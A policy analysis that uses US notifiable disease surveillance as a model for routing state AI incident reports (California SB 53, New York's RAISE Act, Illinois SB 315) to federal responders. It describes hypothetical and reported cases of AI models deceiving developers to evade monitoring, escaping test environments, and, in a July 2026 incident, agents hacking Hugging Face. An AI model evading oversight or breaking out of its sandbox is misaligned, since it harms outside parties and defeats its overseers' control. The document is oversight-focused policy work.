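# Notifiable disease surveillance as a model for routing state AI incident reports to federal responders

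## How disease cases and AI incidents are reported today

Notifiable disease surveillance is how public health authorities in the United States learn of individual cases of certain diseases, such as measles. State law requires a doctor or laboratory that finds a case to report it to a state or local health department. The department investigates and can then choose to send a record of the case, without the patient's name, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

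Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the companies that build the largest AI models to report serious incidents to a state office. The state office may share those reports with other parts of government, but none of the laws designates a federal body to receive them. Health officials have worked for more than a century on much the same problem of getting reports from state offices to federal officials who can use them. Their system is an obvious candidate to copy, but it is easy to misdescribe because its compulsory and voluntary parts look like a single process from the outside.

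### A measles case, from clinic to CDC

Suppose a child with a high fever, a cough and a spreading rash arrives at a clinic, and the doctor suspects measles. *Chapter 7*, the measles chapter of CDC's guidance on vaccine-preventable diseases, recommends both a blood test for the antibodies that appear in the first days of the rash and a throat or nasal swab, which a laboratory tests for the virus's genetic material. Up to this point the doctor is following clinical advice, which has little to do with reporting law.

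Every state and territory has its own laws or regulations listing the diseases that doctors, hospitals and laboratories must report to a health department. A disease on such a list is a reportable condition, and each report to the health department is a case report. CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* describes case reporting as mandatory. Many laboratories send results electronically, and some clinics' record systems send case reports automatically.

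The health department needs to know who the patient is so that it can look for the source of the infection and for further cases. Its investigators collect the child's name, address and date of birth, the vaccination record, the date the rash began, recent travel and the number of people the child has been in contact with. Most of the response happens at this stage, and state and local departments bear much of its cost. According to CDC's measles chapter, containing 16 outbreaks in 2011 cost health departments an estimated $2.7 million to $5.3 million. Federal staff can join at this stage, usually because the state wants their help. For example, if the child flew while infectious, the department can ask a CDC Port Health Station to help trace the other passengers.

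The health department then sends CDC a case notification. For measles, CDC asks the state department to send an e-mail within 24 hours and to include an electronic record of the confirmed case in the next scheduled transmission. The guidance uses the word "should", and CDC explicitly describes case notification as "voluntary" and case reporting as "mandatory" in its general account of the process. The state keeps the patient's name and address, and CDC receives data without direct personal identifiers.

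The electronic record enters CDC's National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS). Software checks that the message is valid and passes the data to the CDC program for the disease, in this case measles. Staff there use the data to recognise outbreaks, track changes in the pattern of disease, and evaluate and fund control work. CDC can also send alerts to health departments and clinicians and help with a large outbreak.

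Information about a single case is therefore sent twice under different rules, first from the clinic to the state and then from the state to CDC. CDC's measles chapter uses the verb "report" for both steps, so a reader could think that both are duties of the same kind.

### The national list and who keeps it

Notifiable conditions are the diseases CDC asks to hear about, and the national list of them is separate from the states' own lists. CDC keeps the national list with the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the organisation of epidemiologists at state, territorial and local health departments. The list has about 120 conditions, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System Supporting Statement Section A* (2025), a filing to the White House budget office. CDC receives notifications from 60 jurisdictions: the 50 states, New York City, Washington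 DC, five territories and three Pacific island states in free association with the United States.

According to CSTE's *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, more than 3,000 state, tribal, local and territorial agencies contribute data, and CDC receives nearly 3 million "case reports" a year, which CDC calls case notifications. The 3,000 presumably includes the local departments that send data to the 60 jurisdictions. At this volume, notifying CDC is clearly routine work for health departments, even though it is voluntary.

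When CSTE makes a disease nationally notifiable, CDC explains in the 2025 filing, its members express a consensus that every state and territory should make the disease reportable under its own law and voluntarily send the data to CDC. Both are recommendations, so a state legislature or health department still has to act on the first before there is much to send under the second.

A disease can therefore be on a state's list without being on the national list, and vice versa. CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* gives the example of coccidioidomycosis, a fungal lung infection. Some states send no cases to CDC because their own law does not make the disease reportable. The national data then lack those states' cases, and CDC cannot fix this by adding a disease to the national list. Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, was not nationally notifiable when CDC made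 its 2025 filing, but eight states and two counties required reports of it.

### How the split arose

Federal disease surveillance began in 1878, when Congress authorised the Marine Hospital Service, the forerunner of the Public Health Service, to collect reports from American consuls overseas on cholera, smallpox, plague and yellow fever, so that the government could impose quarantine before the diseases arrived. According to CDC's *Case Surveillance History*, Congress funded the collection of data and publication of reports in 1879, and extended the weekly collection to states and cities in 1893. In 1902 it directed the Surgeon General, the head of the service, to provide standard forms because the data were not uniform.

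Congress thus authorized the collection of reports, funded their publication and supplied a common form. CDC's summary of these acts mentions no federal requirement for doctors or states to report. Only some states took part at first. The first annual summary, in 1912, covered 10 diseases and used reports from 19 states, the District of Columbia and Hawaii.

The states worked out among themselves which diseases to report. Their health officers began meeting annually in 1903, and Surgeon General Walter Wyman chaired the first meeting and raised the subject of disease surveillance, according to CDC's 2025 filing. By 1912 the states had a list of diseases to report to the Surgeon General, five immediately by telegraph and ten monthly by letter. In the 1950s CDC gave state epidemiologists the job of reaching agreement on the list, and they met to do so in 1951 with the encouragement of CDC's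 chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) grew out of that work. CDC funds CSTE, and the states decide through it, together with CDC, what they will voluntarily report to the agency.

### An AI incident, from developer to Cal OES

The route for reporting AI incidents is much newer than the one for disease cases and, so far, shorter. California's Senate Bill 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any critical safety incident, a category that covers certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, as well as one kind of event that can occur without anyone being hurt.

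As an example of that last kind, suppose engineers at a California company discover that one of their models has been deceiving them to get around the company's monitoring. Because the model did this in ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, it counts as a critical safety incident.

In the measles case, a doctor and a laboratory report an illness that neither of them caused. With AI incidents, the company whose model caused the incident is usually also the one that notices it, judges whether it meets the definition, and files the report. California also accepts reports from the public and protects certain employees who raise concerns, but an outsider would have little chance of seeing the event in this example.

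The company must send its report within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's emergency management agency. Cal OES takes reports through a secure portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center section of its website. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The largest developers also use the portal to submit periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

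Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. The act prescribes no investigation comparable to the health department's interviews and search for further cases. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual anonymised and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed for the Legislature and the Governor. Cal OES or the state Attorney General may also send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, appropriate state agencies or "the federal government", but the act doesn't specify a federal agency, format or point of contact.

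Emergencies have a second reporting path. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That wording seems broad enough to include a federal agency, but the developer has to work out which agency to notify.

### The laws in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed the final version, an amending bill that replaced the earlier text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Developers will report to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*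 (2026). That office may share reports with other government agencies at its discretion.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. He said beforehand that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Illinois developers will report to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency.

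The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its section on incident reports sets no later start date. As written, the act therefore starts the duty to report incidents on the same day as in New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* includes incident reports in a list of duties that begins with the date January 1, 2028. In the act, that date applies to the published safety frameworks and the independent audits that the largest developers must arrange.

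From that day, a developer whose model is used across the country may have to report one incident to all three states. A federal reader who couldn't match the reports could mistake them for three incidents. This kind of duplication is rare with measles, since a patient is in one place and the case ordinarily enters the count through one jurisdiction.

The receiving offices are also less alike than health departments. CDC deals with 60 jurisdictions whose public health staff share a profession and an organisation, CSTE. The AI reports will go to two emergency management agencies, a financial regulator and an attorney general. None of the three statutes includes an equivalent of CSTE.

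Disease reporting and AI incident reporting also developed in different orders. By 1893 Congress had authorized a federal service to collect disease reports from the states, ten years before the health officers' first conference with the Surgeon General and nearly twenty before the states had their list of notifiable diseases. With AI, the states have written closely matching duties first, and there is still no federal recipient for the reports. This could be an advantage, since a federal recipient would at least start with similar definitions in three large states. For now, a state official who wants to forward a report may do so but must work out alone where to send it.

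The table follows both routes, with California as the AI example except where it mentions the other states.

| Step | Measles case | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices | A clinician or laboratory | Usually the developer itself; members of the public may also report |
| First leg | Case report to the state or local health department | Incident report to Cal OES; from January 2027, also to the offices in New York and Illinois |
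| Legal status of the first leg | Mandatory under state law | Mandatory under state law |
| What the state office receives | Diagnosis or test result, with the patient's identity available for the investigation | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved |
| What the state office does | Investigates, looks for further cases, works to stop the spread | Reviews the report |
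| Second leg | Case notification to CDC | Transmission to "the federal government" |
| Legal status of the second leg | Voluntary, and routine in practice | Optional |
| What the second leg carries | Case data without direct personal identifiers, in a standard electronic format | The incident report, with no standard federal format |
| Federal recipient | CDC, through NNDSS | None designated |
| What happens on arrival | CDC programs look for outbreaks and trends, and can offer help | No procedure laid down |

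## The duty to report to the state, and how well it is obeyed

### California's rule for doctors and laboratories

California is a convenient example because it has reporting duties for both doctors and AI developers. Section 2500 of Title 17 of the California Code of Regulations requires health care providers, including doctors, nurses, dentists and coroners, to report any case or suspected case of a listed disease that they know of. They report to the local health officer for the place where the patient lives. They must report measles immediately by telephone, many other infections within one working day, and the least urgent diseases within seven days. When several people in a hospital may know of the same case, the administrator must set up a procedure to ensure that someone reports it.

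The reporting deadline starts when a doctor suspects the disease, so the doctor in the measles example must telephone before the laboratory has finished its test. If the result is negative, the health department can drop the case.

Section 2505 puts a separate duty on the laboratory, which must report a result that points to a listed disease, typically within one working day. The doctor and the laboratory must each report even if the other already has, so a single measles case normally produces two reports. The doctor can report before there is any result, can report diseases that have no quick test, and knows about the patient's symptoms and travel. The laboratory knows little about the patient, but it handles far more positive results than any one doctor and can make reporting part of its routine. If one fails to report, the other's report can still alert the health department, which can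 call the doctor when it receives a positive result with no doctor's report.

Failing to report is a misdemeanour under California's Health and Safety Code. The fine is between $50 and $1,000, a court can add up to 90 days in jail, and each day of delay is a separate offence. Prosecutions seem to be rare, and health departments depend much more on habit, reminders and easy ways to report.

### How many cases reach the health department

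Researchers usually measure compliance by finding cases in an independent source, such as hospital records, and checking how many appear in the health department's files. *Completeness of Notifiable Infectious Disease Reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed such studies published between 1970 and 1999. The share of cases reported ranged from 9% to 99% and depended strongly on the disease. It averaged 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis, and 49% for all other diseases combined.

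The legal duty was much the same for both groups of diseases. A likely reason for the gap is that health departments run dedicated programmes for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases, with staff who look for cases and call clinics that have stopped reporting. For the other diseases, a state with a mandatory reporting law could expect to receive reports of about half the cases.

Reports could also be slow. *Evaluation of Reporting Timeliness of Public Health Surveillance Systems for Infectious Diseases* (Jajosky and Groseclose, 2004) found median delays in national data from 2001 ranging from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for whooping cough. Those delays include every step until the report reached CDC, so the doctor is responsible for only part of them.

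Electronic laboratory reporting, in which the laboratory's computer automatically sends qualifying results to the health department, made reporting much more complete and faster. Effler, Ching-Lee, Bogard and colleagues (1999), in *Statewide System of Electronic Notifiable Disease Reporting From Clinical Laboratories*, compared it with the older methods in Hawaii while three laboratories used both. Of the 357 distinct reports the health department received, 201 came only electronically, 32 came only by the older methods, and 124 came both ways. The electronic reports arrived an average of 3.8 days earlier.

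The overlap between the two lists also allows an estimate of how many cases both missed, using a technique called capture-recapture. Of the 156 reports from the older methods, 124 (79%) also arrived electronically. If the electronic system caught the same share of all cases, its 325 reports imply a true total of about 409, of which the older methods caught 38%. The calculation assumes that the two methods miss cases independently, and it leaves out patients who were never tested.

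A later comparison in Indianapolis found an even larger gain from automated reporting. *A Comparison of the Completeness and Timeliness of Automated Electronic Laboratory Reporting and Spontaneous Reporting of Notifiable Conditions* (Overhage, Grannis and McDonald, 2008) found that automated reporting identified 4.4 times as many cases as staff reported on their own initiative, and 7.9 days earlier.

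These gains came without stiffer penalties. Most missing reports were presumably due to busy people forgetting, or not knowing that a disease was on the list, and a computer that sends every positive result fixes both problems. A doctor also has little to lose by reporting measles, whereas an AI developer that reports an incident is describing a failure of its own product.

### What the AI laws require

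Few companies have a duty to report AI incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under California's definition in January 2026. The number has probably grown, but it will stay far smaller than the number of doctors and laboratories. A state office could plausibly know every company by name and telephone each one monthly, which no health department could do with its doctors. Illinois will collect some of the information needed to do this. From January 2027, it will require the largest developers to file a statement naming their owners and contact points before they operate a frontier model in the state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it will publish a list of those that have filed.

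The table sets out the three states' duties. The California entries follow the text of the act on Counsel Stack, a legal database, and the New York entries mostly follow the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). New York's penalties come from the announcement Governor Kathy Hochul's office made when she signed the first version of the law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
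|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Required contents | Date; why the event qualifies; short plain description; whether internal use was involved | Same four items | Same four items |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
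| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Reports from the public | Accepted; the office may review them | Accepted; the office may review them | Accepted |
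| Employees who speak up | Protected by this act and by general labour law | Protected by general labour law | Protected by this act; may use the Attorney General's hotline |

The four required items are much less than a health department collects about a child with measles. A developer could complete the California form in one paragraph, and the act gives Cal OES no express power to demand further detail, although the developer may file an amended report when it learns more.

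What starts the reporting deadline may matter as much as its length. In New York and Illinois, it starts once a developer has good grounds for thinking an incident has occurred, even if its own investigation isn't finished. This is close to the "suspected case" standard in disease law. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it doesn't start until engineers have confirmed what happened. That might take weeks if the model deceives its overseers.

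The maximum fines for AI developers are at least a thousand times what a California doctor faces. California and Illinois class a developer as large at $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of that, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. California's penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report but doesn't face the $1 million penalty if it fails to.

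Nobody can yet say how well developers comply. California's annual summaries start in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. None of them will include incidents that no one reported, so a low number could mean that there were few incidents or that companies did not report them.

### The proposal to cut 15 days to 48 hours

California may soon shorten its deadline. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency prepared in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. The report recommends cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives the same figure in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*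 and also reports a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions expanded incident reporting but gives no deadline.

The change needs legislation because the 15-day deadline is written into the act, and the recommendations are not legally binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. At the start of December, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He also planned an executive order so that state agencies could begin administrative work early. Such an order could prepare Cal OES for a shorter deadline but couldn't impose one on developers. The new Legislature was to be sworn in on December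 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he wants to put "full incident reporting" into law.

A 48-hour deadline in California would be the shortest ordinary deadline of the three states. But if the 48 hours still started only at "discovery", a California report could arrive after the New York report on the same incident. Adopting the "reasonable belief" wording of the other two states would probably speed up reporting as much as shortening the deadline.

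### Who could do the laboratory's job

The AI laws require only the developer to report, so the state has no equivalent of the laboratories that report disease cases. Employees, victims, auditors and cloud providers might each do part of that job.

Employees see the most. If an engineer finds that a model has been deceiving the company's monitoring, a few dozen colleagues may know within a day, while nobody outside the company will. California's general labour law protects employees who report their employer to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that failing to report an incident is a violation, so this protection covers an employee who reveals an incident the company has kept quiet. The institute adds that companies have a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report, because otherwise a worried employee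 may go to the Attorney General about an incident that Cal OES already knows about.

California's protection against retaliation covers employees but not contractors, although developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they warn of catastrophic dangers, even if no law has been broken, but the act doesn't make clear who belongs to that group. The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. The November report recommends extending protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

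Even with those changes, an employee would be a poor substitute for a laboratory. Laboratories routinely report every positive result at no risk to themselves, while an employee reports once, in an exceptional case, and may lose a career over it. The employee's report and the developer's may also go to different offices, since the developer reports to Cal OES while the act directs protected warnings of catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Someone in the state government would have to notice that both reports concern the same event.

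**Victims** have no reason to protect the developer, and there are more of them than there used to be. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A company that finds an intruder in its systems can report it through the Cal OES portal as a member of the public. But it first has to work out that the intruder was an AI model and whose model it was, and it may not be able to tell either from its logs. Cal OES isn't required to read the report. Incidents that stay inside the developer's own network have no victim to report them.

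**Auditors** will have good access to internal records but may see them too late. Illinois will require an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. An auditor could find incidents that the company should have reported, much as a researcher can find unreported cases by comparing hospital records with the health department's files. This would help check that reporting is complete but would do little to make it faster, because an incident could be eleven months old when the auditor finds it.

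Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to Jefferson Public Radio. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself. It would also have auditors give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News. An auditor with continuous access and a duty to report incidents directly to the state would be the closest equivalent anyone has proposed to the laboratory in disease surveillance, but the published accounts of the recommendations describe ongoing assessment, not a separate duty to report incidents.

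**Cloud providers** rent out the computers on which many developers train and run their models. They can see how much computing power a customer uses and how much data leaves the network, so they might notice a large job that no one can explain, or a model copying itself to another server. They would not normally read the customer's data, and could hardly tell from traffic figures alone that a model had deceived its developer. None of the three laws requires a cloud provider to report incidents involving a customer's model, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider. The November report recommends that developers plan with cloud providers for shutting down a dangerous model, as Al Bayan describes, and a provider asked to do this would at least know that something had gone wrong.

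The substitutes work best when an incident has effects outside the company, and worst for deception and loss of control inside it. For those incidents, the state depends on the developer and on employees willing to risk reporting them. The state also could not reliably estimate how many incidents it had missed, because capture-recapture needs two lists with a reasonable number of cases appearing on both.

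### What press reports miss

Journalists and volunteers may provide another check on developers' reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news coverage, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. If such a database reflected the true pattern of incidents reasonably well, a state could compare developers' reports with it, and the lack of an AI counterpart to the laboratories that report disease would matter less.

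*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on driverless cars, one of the few areas of AI with compulsory reports to compare against. California requires every company testing driverless cars on public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and to report the miles driven each year.

They borrowed from epidemiology the idea that officials can place an outbreak in a phase even when the case counts are poor. Their six phases are:

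1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody was looking.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear sporadically.
3. **Rapid expansion, unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
4. **Endemic, unmitigated:** incidents settle at a persistently high level.
5. **Endemic, mitigated:** incidents continue, but less often and with less harm.
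6. **Rare, mitigated:** controls work and incidents are infrequent.

Abraham and colleagues applied a set of rules that put each month into a phase according to how high the incident count was and whether it was rising. They did this separately for the press-based database and the DMV's collision reports, and the two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months.

The press and DMV data showed the same phase in 15.3% of months. Given how often each source produced each phase, two unrelated series would have matched in 9.7% of months by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the press data were almost useless for telling which phase the DMV data would show.

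Much of the disagreement arises because the press-based database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and the rules put every such month in the first phase. The DMV received at least one collision report every month, so its data never fell into that phase and those months could not match. In the remaining months, the two sources agreed only about a third of the time. The underlying counts were also only weakly correlated (0.123), and shifting the press data by up to six months to allow for late coverage produced no significant correlation. The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates it gives span 74.

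A statistical test for sudden changes found five turning points in the DMV data but only two of them in the press data. Abraham and colleagues say the missing three probably include changes in testing during the pandemic. They argue that people who know an industry can do better than the statistical test. From their own reading of the press reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a serious crash in October 2023. This is encouraging, but they already knew the industry's history, so it is a weak test of what a panel could do in real time.

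The result suggests that a state can't rely on public sources to reveal what developers leave out, even for cars that crash in full view on city streets. Most of what happens inside an AI company would be harder for a journalist to see. The study doesn't show that voluntary reporting by developers would fail, because the database records what journalists noticed and the study didn't examine reports that companies volunteer.

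Compulsory reports may also be incomplete. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to the federal road safety regulator, which fined the company $1.5 million in 2024. Cruise was reporting on its own conduct and owned the video of the crash. A frontier AI developer will usually also be reporting on itself and holding the evidence, but without bystanders who saw what happened.

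Unlike frontier developers, driverless-car companies also report how much their technology is used. The number of driverless-car incidents reported in the press was roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, but the number per million miles appeared to fall, although the trend was too uncertain to rule out chance. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that a raw count mixes the rate of harm with the amount of use and people's willingness to report. None of the four items on the state incident forms measures use. If reports to Cal OES doubled in a year, the forms alone wouldn't show whether models had become more dangerous or more widely used, or whether developers were reporting more honestly.

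## Shared case definitions

Federal officials can add up reports from several states only if each state counts the same thing. Health departments manage this with case definitions, which are written criteria for deciding whether an illness counts as a case and how certain the department is. The three AI laws already define a critical safety incident in the same words, but the definition is so narrow that it may not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

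### How CSTE makes a definition

The states agreed on a common list of diseases by 1912, but CDC and CSTE did not publish uniform case definitions until 1990. Until then, two states could use different criteria to count cases of the same disease.

A definition now begins as a position statement, a document that proposes criteria for a disease and argues for tracking it. CDC staff can help write one, but the sponsor must be a CSTE member who practises epidemiology for a government health authority. According to a 2022 CDC filing, CSTE's national office then reviews the draft, a group of specialists checks it, and members of the executive board see it before it goes to the voting members, who decide at the annual conference. They consider how severe and common the disease is, how easily it spreads, whether it is preventable, how it affects the community and whether health departments need to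 act.

CSTE can approve a definition without asking every state to use it. It did this in 2021 for alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat that can follow a tick bite. States that choose to track the allergy use the standard definition, and can send their cases to CDC if CDC asks for them. CSTE calls this "standardized surveillance". When CSTE makes a disease nationally notifiable, it also recommends that every state require reports. Standardized surveillance would suit AI incidents for now, since most states have no law requiring anyone to report them.

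CDC must also agree before a disease joins the national list. Even then, some states have reasons not to make it reportable. The fungus that causes coccidioidomycosis, the lung infection missing from some states' data, lives in dry soil, mainly in the Southwest. A state where it doesn't grow has little reason to pay for reporting, and CDC says the main burden on health departments is the initial cost of programming new diseases into their systems. CDC's overview of the national system adds that states can also differ in how certain a case must be before they send it.

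### The three tiers of a mumps case

The mumps case definition that took effect in 2012, for example, combines clinical criteria (what the doctor sees), laboratory criteria (test results) and epidemiological criteria (whom the patient has been near).

| Tier | Clinical criteria | Laboratory criteria | Epidemiological criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Swollen salivary gland, or inflamed testicle or ovary, with no likelier explanation | None | None |
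| Suspected, by the other route | No symptoms | Positive test | None |
| Probable | Salivary gland swelling for at least two days, or inflamed testicle or ovary with no likelier explanation | Positive test for early antibodies, *or* the epidemiological link | Link to a probable or confirmed case, or to a group with an outbreak |
| Confirmed | Salivary gland swelling for at least two days, or a known complication such as meningitis or hearing loss | Virus found by genetic test or culture | None |

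Suppose a student visits a campus clinic on Monday with a swollen jaw. If the doctor can't find another explanation, the student is a suspected case of mumps. By Wednesday the swelling has lasted two days and the health department has learned that her room-mate is a confirmed case, so she becomes a probable case without any test. On Friday a laboratory finds the virus's genetic material in a swab from her cheek, and the department reclassifies her as a confirmed case. If the swab had been negative, she could have remained a probable case, because the test misses some infections.

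The tiers let the department act right away and still produce a reliable count later. A positive laboratory test alone doesn't confirm a case, since a person without symptoms is classified only as a suspected case.

### Definitions for new hazards

A new hazard may appear between CSTE's annual conferences. In early July 2019, doctors in Wisconsin told the state health department about several previously healthy teenagers with severe lung injuries, all of whom had been vaping. Illinois soon found similar patients. No one knew the cause, and no laboratory could test for it.

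CDC worked out a definition with state epidemiologists and issued it on August 30, about 50 days after the first reports. A confirmed case had to meet four conditions:

- the patient had vaped in the 90 days before symptoms began;
- a chest X-ray or scan showed abnormal patches in the lungs;
- tests for lung infection were negative;
- the medical record suggested no other plausible cause.

A case was probable if the patient either had an infection or had not had all the tests, and the doctors did not think infection alone explained the injury.

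The national total then fell from more than 450 possible cases in early September to 380 confirmed and probable cases a week later, as states started to apply the definition. The smaller number was more useful because it described patients with the same condition, whom investigators could compare. More than two months after CDC had a working definition, its scientists found a likely cause. Vitamin E acetate, an oily additive in some cannabis vaping products, was in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and from none of the healthy people they tested.

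COVID-19 took longer, even though it had a laboratory test from the start. A laboratory confirmed the first American case on January 20, 2020, and CSTE issued an interim definition 76 days later, on April 5. The disease became nationally notifiable that month, according to CDC. CDC already had criteria for deciding whom to test, but tests were scarce, and counting only positive tests missed many sick people. The interim definition added a tier of probable cases, which included people without a confirming test who had symptoms and a known exposure, or whose death certificates listed COVID-19.

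On April 14, New York City added more than 3,700 probable deaths to its total, and CDC began including probable cases and deaths in the national count. Some states kept publishing only confirmed cases for months, so the national total, though better than before, still mixed two ways of counting.

In both emergencies CDC and the states had a definition within eleven weeks, because they already had an organisation through which to agree on one and didn't need new laws. The AI definition is written into three state statutes, so correcting it would probably take three bills.

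### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's bill list substantively the same four. The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments to the Senate's text. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three laws as the beginning of a common state model.

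| Kind of incident | What must happen, in all three states | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes a copy | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm | Yes, or property must suffer very large damage |
| Loss of control | The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
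| Deception of the developer | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

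The harm thresholds lead to some odd results. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. The weights provision requires a death or injury, so it doesn't apply. The catastrophic harm provision doesn't apply either, even if the weights are worth billions of dollars, because people stole them and the model itself did none of the things on the list.

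The developer would therefore have no duty under these acts to report the theft to the state. A duty might arise months later if someone used the stolen model to injure people, but by then the developer might be unable to connect the injury to the theft. A federal responder would want to hear about the theft on the first day, while it still had a chance of tracing the copy. A comparable rule for measles would have doctors report only the patients who developed serious complications.

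The wording on catastrophic harm is also unclear, because the acts refer to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" without specifying how large that harm must be. The natural reading is that a developer reports only if the catastrophe happens, with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue that a smaller loss also counts if it comes from the kind of event the definition describes. No state has publicly settled the point yet.

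The deception provision is the exception, since it doesn't require a victim. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes California's law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. That is a fair summary of three of the provisions, but it omits deception, which is probably the one most likely to apply to a company's internal testing. The provision covers only deception aimed at the developer, so it doesn't apply when a model lies to a member of the public.

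### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safety systems for the test. Only California's law was in force at the time, but under the shared definition, New York and Illinois would classify the incident the same way California would.

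The weights provision would not have required a report even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights, because nobody is known to have been injured. The loss-of-control provision did not apply for the same reason, although agents that escape a test and break into another company are a very clear example of lost control.

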